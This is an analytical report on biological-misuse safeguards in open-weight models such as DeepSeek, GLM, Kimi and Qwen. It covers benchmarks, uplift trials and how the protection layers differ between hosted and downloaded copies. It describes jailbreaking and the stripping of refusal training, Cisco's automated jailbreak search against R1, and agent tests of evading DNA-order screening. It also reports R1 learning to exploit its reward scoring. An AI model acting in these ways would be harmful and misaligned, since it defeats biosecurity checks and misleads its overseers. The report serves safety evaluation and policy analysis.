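# Biological misuse safeguards in Chinese frontier and open-weight language models

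## Biological safeguards and open-weight models

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text, including much of published biology, and uses them to produce text, computer code and, increasingly, actions in other software. Biological misuse means using such a model to help plan, make or release a harmful biological agent or toxin. A safeguard is any measure in a model's training, hosting or release that makes the model less useful for harmful purposes.

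The possible safeguards depend on where the model runs. Most people use a hosted service, where the model runs on computers belonging to its developer or another provider, and users send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that turn a request into an answer. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on Chinese models, describes a gradient of openness, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone may download under various licences.

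"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open-source". An open-source release should include the weights and enough code and information for outsiders to study how the developer built the system, although Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that researchers still argue over how much that requires. An open-weight release can leave the training data and development history opaque, so outsiders usually have to take a developer's word for what biological material it left out of the training data.

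### Why knowledge is only one step

A biological attack takes much more than information. The attacker has to choose an agent, obtain it, produce it in a harmful form and quantity, and release it, all without falling ill or attracting notice. Much of the laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill people gain by practicing a procedure and making mistakes alongside someone experienced, which written instructions mostly leave out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attack still failed. A chatbot that recited textbook facts would probably not have changed that, since the same facts are available in a library.

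Concerns about newer models focus mostly on the later steps. A model that can read an account of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong does part of an experienced colleague's job. To find out whether current models do this well enough to matter, testers try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the internet and other ordinary sources alone. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model. Specialists may gain little because they already know the answers, and complete beginners may gain little because they cannot carry out the model's instructions, so a test on either group can miss an effect on people in between.

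Marginal risk is the danger a new model adds beyond that of models already available. A model might give considerable uplift over the internet but add almost no marginal risk, because an equally helpful model has been available to download for months. Arguments about whether one more release matters often depend on whether the speaker is comparing the new model with the internet or with existing models.

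### The layers of protection

Developers and hosts can add protection at five points, and these follow roughly the order in which a model comes into the world.

Safeguards can start in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires its general knowledge. In pretraining data filtering, a developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The resulting gap in knowledge is part of the model, so every copy has it. But hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary medical research, so a broad filter makes the model somewhat less useful for legitimate work, while a narrow one misses some hazardous material.

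The clearest recent Chinese example of data filtering concerns hacking. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. No outside party has verified those figures. Even by Moonshot's account, the filtered model still beat its predecessor, so filtering reduced the capability but did not stop it from growing between models. It is unclear how far the result applies to biology. General coding skill can make up for a lot of missing hacking knowledge, but general scientific reasoning may or may not do the same for missing laboratory detail.

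Refusal training follows pretraining and teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place, so people can get around it by jailbreaking or tampering. Jailbreaking means wording or framing a request so that the model answers what it was trained to refuse. Testers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers when they use a jailbreak. Tampering means changing a downloaded model so that its safeguards no longer work. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that most models, open and closed, go through some training of this kind. A downloaded copy therefore usually includes refusal training, but whoever holds the copy can remove it.

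Classifiers are separate systems that screen a hosted model's inputs or outputs and block dangerous exchanges. They work only because the host stands between the user and the model, which also allows subtler responses than blocking. According to the benchmark notes in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), when Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, refused a request under its usage policy, an older Claude model automatically took over the request. Screening can also hinder honest users. When agents built by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because, as CBS News reports, the guardrails on leading closed models wrongly flagged its defensive work as an attack. A developer can publish a classifier along with its model's weights but cannot make anyone switch it on.

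A host can also monitor accounts over time and detect patterns that aren't visible in a single exchange. Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system that Anthropic oversees. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer would have had no accounts to monitor.

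The last decision is whether to release the weights at all. A developer can keep a model on its own servers, or offer it there first and run tests before publishing the weights. It cannot take the weights back after publishing them. The Indian Express notes that once the files have spread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than it is with a hosted service. A licence can attach conditions, but someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to care about breaching them.

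| Layer | Who controls it | Does it go along with a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | The developer, before training | Yes, until someone trains the copy on the missing material |
| Refusal training | The developer, after pretraining | Yes, but the holder of the copy can undo it |
| Classifiers | Whoever hosts the model | No |
| Account monitoring | Whoever hosts the model | No |
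| Decision to release weights | The developer, within whatever rules its government sets | No; publication uses it up |

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". This is true for the third and fourth rows of the table but probably too strong for the first, because adding knowledge to a model takes more work than getting it to stop refusing.

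An open-weight model usually also has a hosted version. Moonshot sells access to Kimi through its own API, and DeepSeek's documentation for its V4 models treats API use and open-source deployment as separate cases. Other companies host the same weights under their own terms. The same model can therefore have full protection on one website, less on another, and only the safeguards from its training on a private server. Test results from the developer's API may reflect classifiers that are not part of the downloaded weights, so a safety result is hard to interpret without knowing which version the testers used.

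### The developers and their models

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release capable models openly. Five of them come up repeatedly in discussions of biological risk.

DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, drew wide attention to Chinese models with R1, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, modification and redistribution. It used the same licence for its much larger V4 Pro. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) lists the licence for the April preview, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists it for the official version that later replaced the preview. Test results from the spring of 2026 therefore concern the preview.

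Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, makes the GLM models. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has tighter terms. When Z.ai announced the model, before releasing the weights, Bloomberg's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model* described the licence as permissive. Z.ai released the weights after what it described as about two weeks of safety evaluation and hardening. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) then reported that some companies above a revenue threshold that sell access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai. This condition addresses security rather than money or credit, but it applies to large hosting firms and not to individuals who have a copy of the model.

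Moonshot AI makes the Kimi series. The Wire China (2026) dates the launch of Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, dates the release of its weights to 27 July. A year earlier, for Kimi K2, Moonshot had added one paragraph to the MIT licence requiring very large commercial users to display the model's name. Moonshot uses its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, this licence permits use, modification and redistribution, keeps the display rule, and requires a separate agreement from companies that offer the model as a service and bill more than 20 million dollars a year.

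Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, released Hy4 in November 2026. Tencent said its own testing found that Hy4 could not meaningfully make harmful biological experiments easier to carry out, Reuters reported (Sunil and Baptista, *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*). The company promised to release the weights later, together with a report on its safety testing. In a press release of 17 November, it already described Hy4 as one of the world's leading open-source models but did not say that the weights had been released (Tencent, 2026).

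The fifth developer is the internet company Alibaba, whose Qwen family comes in many sizes. Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as the MIT licence. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama, from the American company Meta, as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face.

| Model | Developer | First on offer | Weights public | Source for the dates |
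|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | January 2025 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (preview) | DeepSeek | 23 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | NVIDIA |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | Willison |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | The Wire China; Willison |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | About two weeks later | IlSoftware.it |
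| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | Metro Libre |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 4 November 2026 | Promised for later | Sunil and Baptista |

All five layers remained in force or available to the developer between the dates in the two columns, a period of three days for GLM-5.2 and eleven or twelve days for the two Kimi models.

Kimi K3 is easier to download than to run. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on clusters of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. A home computer cannot run it, but a university, a company or anyone prepared to rent the machines could. Smaller open-weight models need far less hardware but are less capable. Moonshot itself reported that K3 trailed the best American models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in overall performance. Capability lag expresses such a gap as the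 time one group of models takes to reach the measured ability that another group had earlier.

Developers outside China also release open-weight models, including OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemma), Meta (Muse Glimmer) and the French company Mistral. By late 2025, however, Chinese developers held most of the top places among open models. In December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the best-placed American open model, on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between answers. Mistral Large 3 was the only other non-Chinese model in the top 25. Such leaderboards can be gamed, as Meinhardt and colleagues warn, and the ranking is now a year old. Downloads were much closer, with Chinese developers accounting for 17.1% of those on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 and American developers for 15.8%.

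The argument over open weights does not follow national lines either. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that these models help defenders and let outsiders find and fix flaws. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that he thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

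The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do much of the official testing of such models. Outside testers have reported that several leading Chinese models have weak protection against biological misuse. If they are right, the United States and China may face a weakest-link problem, in which the least protected model determines everyone's safety because an attacker can choose whichever model refuses least. How much danger do the Chinese models add to what is already available, including American open-weight models? Can any agreement between Washington and Beijing reduce that added danger once capable weights circulate freely?

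## How much biological help Chinese models could give

A failed safeguard does harm only if the model can give useful biological help, so testers measure biological ability separately from willingness to answer. By late 2026 the leading Chinese models were scoring far higher than human specialists on written tests of laboratory virology. There is much less evidence from people using the models. In the largest public trial of beginners working in a laboratory, language models made little measurable difference, but the participants used American models from mid-2025.

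### How testers measure biological ability

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods for testing models. In automated tests, a program gives every model the same questions or tasks and marks the answers. In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge, for instance, how well it plans a new experiment. In human uplift trials, researchers compare what one group of people achieves with a model to what another group achieves without it. Trials come closest to measuring uplift but are slow and expensive, so most of the published numbers come from automated tests.

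These tests vary a lot in quality. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research institute Epoch AI examined the three that developers used most. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, many of which read like a science quiz. It was designed mainly to help researchers make models forget hazardous facts, not to test practical skill. LAB-Bench covers everyday research work such as interpreting figures and finding errors planted in published protocols. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear how finding a planted error relates to risk.

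They put more weight on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions are about working out why a virology laboratory experiment has gone wrong. The question writers aimed to test tacit knowledge and tried to avoid anything a web search would answer. They also left out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score shows that a model has knowledge close to the dangerous kind, but not that it can plan an attack.

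Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in sixteen tries on the shortest questions and almost never on the longest. Expert virologists who had internet access and answered questions only in their own specialities averaged 22.1%.

### What the leading models score

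The most recent comparison is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the American company published in November with its first open-weight model, Beam. Reflection ran 13 open-weight models three times each on four written biology tests from SecureBio. For the VCT, it used the 107 questions in the July 2026 edition that need no images, on which experts scored 21.1%.

| Test | What the questions cover | Expert reference | Best Chinese model | Beam |
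|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 31% | GLM-5.2, 60.7% | 61.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | Research problems with free-form answers | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 37.9% |

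For the last three tests, the expert reference score is higher than a typical expert's, so the gap between the models and typical experts is slightly wider than the table shows. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% on the VCT, level with Beam, and Kimi K3 scored 50.5%.

Reflection had a reason to want high scores for rival models, because they support its argument that Beam adds little to what people can already download. World-Class Biology has a further weakness, because the three language models that graded the answers (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b) were also among the 13 being tested. The other three tests use fixed answer keys. On the VCT, the best model scored more than twice as high as the experts, and a biased choice of settings seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

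American models have this knowledge too. All 13 models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Muse Glimmer, beat the expert reference on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Beam came first by a fraction of a point. If marginal risk depended only on written knowledge, another Chinese release would add little to what American companies have already published.

Reflection also tested the models as agents that could write and run code over many steps. In one task, the agent had to divide a long DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin. Eleven of the 13 models solved all ten examples at least once, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on every attempt. The models did worse at a second task, getting a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and none averaged above 46.2%. Ten examples is a small sample, and nobody ordered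 or assembled any DNA in either task. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly limited finding about specialised biological software. Agents could begin to interact with the software, which could lower the expertise a user needs, but the researchers called for separate tests of whether agents can design anything with it.

Reflection compared open-weight models only with one another. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, compared GLM-5.2 with two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and reportedly found it only a few months behind them on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives this finding without scores, relaying a TechCrunch report. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, so refusals did not lower its scores.

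Steph Guerra leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research organisation. In a RAND interview, she says her team tested a few open-weight models for biosecurity risk and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, the most advanced available. She also says that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was cheap. She names neither the models nor the tests, and "quite comparable" could mean anything from no gap to one of several months. Her finding agrees with SaferAI's but does not make it more precise.

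Developers themselves have added little evidence. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published information on whether DeepSeek or Alibaba had tested for biological risk, and found none for xAI or Mistral either. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes for open weights, and most met none.

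Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) was an early Chinese assessment that covered biology. It could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in the "yellow zone", the middle of its three risk levels, for biological and chemical risk.

### How far behind the frontier

Capability lag matters for biology because closed developers tie their protections to how capable a model is. Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. If open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, a similarly capable model will be available to download a few months later, with no guarantee of the same protections.

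CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put its lag at about eight months. To reach that figure it had to boil many test results down to one number per model, and it used item response theory, a method from exam research. Suppose a group of students answers a set of questions. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, a statistician can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and test tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

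p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), work out to e^(θ − δ), so a given gap in ability between two models multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 points multiply the odds by about three and 400 points by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, which has very different effects on different tasks:

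| Task | Chance that V4 Pro solves it | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 99% |
| Middling | 50% | 93% |
| Hard | 10% | 61% |

Two models can therefore get similar scores on an easy test and very different scores on a hard one. To convert the score into a time lag, CAISI looked for the American model that V4 Pro most resembled. This was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

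The lag is much shorter by DeepSeek's own figures. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results and included some private ones, so developers had less chance to train on them or pick the flattering ones. This is a good reason to trust CAISI's figure more as a measure of general ability, but the figure doesn't measure biological ability.

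| Who measured | Model | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, as CAISI reads its figures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests of DeepSeek's choosing | About 2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber and biology | A few months |

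CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 are based on the release dates of the American models that it matched in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Part of the difference between eight months and six is that GLM-5.2 is a better model, but CAISI also left ARC-AGI-2 out of its calculation for GLM-5.2. V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points on that test, a set of abstract puzzles.

The gap also changes over time. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the recent gap of 4 to 7 months is clearly narrower. A lag measured on release day also grows until the next open release, because closed developers keep releasing models.

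None of the longer figures is strong evidence about biology. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and biology is only part of the two science tests. On those two tests, V4 Pro came close to the best American model, with 74% against 79% for GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience and 90% against 96% on GPQA-Diamond. It trailed by 33 to 39 points on the hardest cyber, software and reasoning tests.

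The scores are close partly because the tests were fairly easy for both models, and errors in the questions may limit how high any model can score. Still, if V4 Pro were as far behind in science as it was overall, GPT-5.5 should have beaten it by much more than five points on FrontierScience. V4 Pro also matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had been out for about two months, within the margin of error. V4 Pro's lag in science, and perhaps in biology, was therefore probably shorter than eight months.

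Even if V4 Pro really is eight months behind, it matches a model from August 2025, three months after Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protection. Open-weight models had therefore probably passed Opus 4's level of general ability by April 2026.

### From written answers to laboratory work

Anthropic's decision was a precaution. Ho and Berg thought it largely justified, but they did not think the tests behind such decisions gave strong evidence that models could help amateurs build a biological weapon. They argue that a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to help much. But a good score is ambiguous, because nobody knows how much a model that answers well in writing would help someone get an experiment to work.

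Many of the other evaluations disclosed too little to fill the gap. In one trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set a threshold of five times the score of people who had only the internet. That group scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic did not explain what range of scores was possible. Developers may leave out some details to avoid helping attackers, but publishing the range of possible scores would hardly help them. Ho and Berg concluded that trials in real laboratories would probably be needed.

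*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, from measuring liquids accurately to producing a harmless virus. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off.

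Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also tended to get further before failing. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the model group than in the internet group.

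Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

The trial is evidence against a very large effect on beginners, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and both groups did far worse. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

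Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and a beginner may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used the models more did not get better results in growing cells. More experienced users might have caught the mistakes, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

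Brent and McKelvey (2025) are much more worried. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they say they think safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and they conclude from examples that existing models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They have in mind someone determined to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues recruited mostly undergraduates and paid them by the hour, so the argument and the trial are only partly comparable. But Brent and McKelvey's examples show what a model will explain, and many people in the trial failed even with an explanation in front of them.

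The trial included no Chinese models, but its results may still apply to DeepSeek V4 Pro. For roughly the last two weeks, participants had access to GPT-5, the model that CAISI found most similar to V4 Pro. If biological ability tracks general ability, most of the help in the trial came from models no stronger than V4 Pro, and the results are a rough guide to what beginners could have done with it. They are a poorer guide to GLM-5.2, which CAISI matched with an American model from December 2025, and poorer still to Kimi K3, which is newer. Tencent's statement that Hy4 cannot meaningfully make harmful experiments easier is also a claim about uplift, and no written test could establish it.

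In a small trial, Reflection gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten had access to Beam and ten to Kimi K3, a Chinese model. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi users, but one Kimi user who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's points.

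Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material uplift. The trial can't support a conclusion that strong, because it had no internet-only group and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Some of the zeros may also reflect refusals rather than gaps in what the models know. The typical participant clearly failed, but an average or median is a poor guide to this kind of risk because a single person could carry out an attack. With only ten people per group, the trial cannot show whether the Kimi user's score of 56 was a fluke or whether the model really helps a small minority of users.

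## What tests of DeepSeek have found

The best-known claim about a Chinese model and biological weapons comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In an interview published on the *ChinaTalk* podcast on 5 February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, he said a DeepSeek model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's bioweapons tests (Schneider, 2025). Some press reports conflated this with a separate test by the networking company Cisco. DeepSeek later published its own safety results, which help show how much each claim establishes.

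### Anthropic's claim

According to ChinaTalk's transcript of the interview, Amodei said Anthropic tests whether models can generate information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model was about the worst Anthropic had ever tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" to stop it from giving such information. He was responding to the host, Jordan Schneider, who had asked whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei also called DeepSeek's staff talented engineers and urged them to take AI safety seriously.

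Amodei then said that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the year after. He attributed DeepSeek's result to missing blocks, so his complaint was mainly about the model's failure to refuse, not its ability. Three months later, Anthropic made its precautionary decision about its own Claude Opus 4.

The claim is hard to assess because Anthropic published no data to support it. Amodei did not say which version of the model Anthropic tested, how many questions it used or how other models scored. He also did not say whether Anthropic used DeepSeek's hosted service or ran the downloaded weights, which matters because DeepSeek screens conversations on its own service.

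Amodei also had reasons to want DeepSeek to look bad. In the same interview, he said that DeepSeek might be joining the few companies able to train frontier models, and that Anthropic's main competitors were whoever released strong models, with or without open weights. He wanted tighter American controls on chip exports to China, including a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip. Evidence that a Chinese rival was reckless would help both his business and his policy argument. These interests are a reason to want to see the test data, but they aren't evidence that he was wrong. Someone merely trying to damage DeepSeek would probably not have volunteered that its model was harmless for now, and Amodei also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

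### Cisco's test

On 31 January, Singer, Karbasi and colleagues at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported a 100% attack success rate against R1. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities. A program searched for a jailbreak to get each model tested to comply with each request, and people checked the results. The testing cost less than $50 in total.

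Only a few of the 50 requests can have concerned biology, and the headline figure combines all the categories. The figure is also less damning of R1 when compared with other models' results in the same test. The attack success rate was 96% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Only the best models did much better, with rates of 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Capacity reported, and 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

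R1 and Llama therefore differed on two requests out of 50. If the two models were equally easy to jailbreak, there would be about a one-in-four chance that Llama was the one to refuse both. The test is good evidence that R1's safeguards were much weaker than those of o1-preview and Claude, but little evidence that they were weaker than those of Llama, the American model that people could download.

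Singer and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including the reinforcement learning that taught R1 to reason, may have compromised its safety. Their test can't show this, because it compared finished models that differed in many ways, and the model that did best, o1-preview, also reasons before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of R1, provides somewhat better evidence. It found signs that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model. But the study also gives another possible explanation for R1's harmful answers, that DeepSeek had not given the model extensive safety training.

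The timing made it easy to confuse Cisco's result with Amodei's claim. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Raises Bioweapons Safety Concerns in Anthropic Testing* reported one directly after the other. Muchai wrote in *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’ on a critical bioweapons data safety test* that Amodei had found the weakness in R1, although Amodei named no version. A reader who combined such reports could conclude that R1 had failed 100% of a set of bioweapons tests, which neither Anthropic nor Cisco had reported.

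The researchers' 50 prompts were harmful requests, and for each one their program searched for a way past R1's refusals. The 100% rate means that the search always succeeded, but it does not show how often R1 would have refused the requests if asked directly. Fortune (2025) mistakenly described the prompts as common jailbreaks when it reported that R1 "failed every single test".

### What DeepSeek has published

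*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the model, includes DeepSeek's own figures on harmful requests in general. It appeared in *Nature* in September 2025 after peer review. Its safety report includes leaderboard results that DeepSeek collected in April 2025, about three months after it released the weights, so these results could not have informed the release. DeepSeek may have run other tests before the release.

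Guo and colleagues describe a classifier, which they call a risk control system, on DeepSeek's hosted service. The system checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If one matches, it sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3 with 11 safety standards, and V3's output determines whether the service withdraws the answer. One standard forbids advice on making dangerous items and lists "controlled biochemicals" alongside weapons, ammunition and drugs. DeepSeek published the instructions it gives V3 and recommended that other companies hosting R1 set up something similar.

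To measure safety with and without the classifier, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was unsafe. DeepSeek then combined the questions at random with a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks and ran the test again.

| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers under jailbreak |
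|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with classifier | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with classifier | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

On direct questions, R1 without the classifier was only slightly worse than GPT-4o. When jailbroken, it was far worse than anything else in the table, including Qwen2.5, another Chinese open-weight model. The comparison is a little unfair to R1 because the American figures include any classifiers those companies run on their own services. But a downloaded copy of R1 has no classifier, so the first row is the relevant one for open weights.

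These results agree with Cisco's for R1 but differ widely for GPT-4o, which complied with 86% of requests in Cisco's test and 30.4% in DeepSeek's. Much of the gap probably comes from Cisco trying harder to jailbreak the models. Cisco counted a success if its program found any jailbreak that worked on a request, while DeepSeek paired its questions with jailbreaks at random. Cisco's method is closer to what a persistent attacker would do, while DeepSeek's is better at separating models that are very easy to jailbreak, such as R1, from those that take some effort.

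The way DeepSeek trained R1 may be part of the reason. The last stage of training ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences, including a score for safety, only in the final 400. Guo and colleagues found that with more steps using these rewards, the model tended to learn to exploit the scoring system.

Guo and colleagues write that R1 does exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, the group that includes terrorism. Some of their results don't support this. R1 gave unsafe answers to only 6.6% of these questions with the classifier, but to 28.9% without it, the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

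DeepSeek also ran HarmBench, the source of Cisco's requests, without jailbreaks. R1 scored 35 out of 100 for safety without the classifier, compared with 83 for Qwen2.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Guo and colleagues attribute the low score to copyright failures, such as writing out song lyrics on request. If so, some of the failures in Cisco's random sample may also have involved lyrics rather than weapons. R1's visible reasoning also lowered its score, which rose to 58 when DeepSeek hid the reasoning and counted only the final answer.

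None of this measures biological safeguards. The written description of DeepSeek's categories covers violence, terrorism, drug-making and cybercrime but does not mention biology, and the results include no separate rate for biological requests. A model could therefore score well overall and still answer every question about pathogens.

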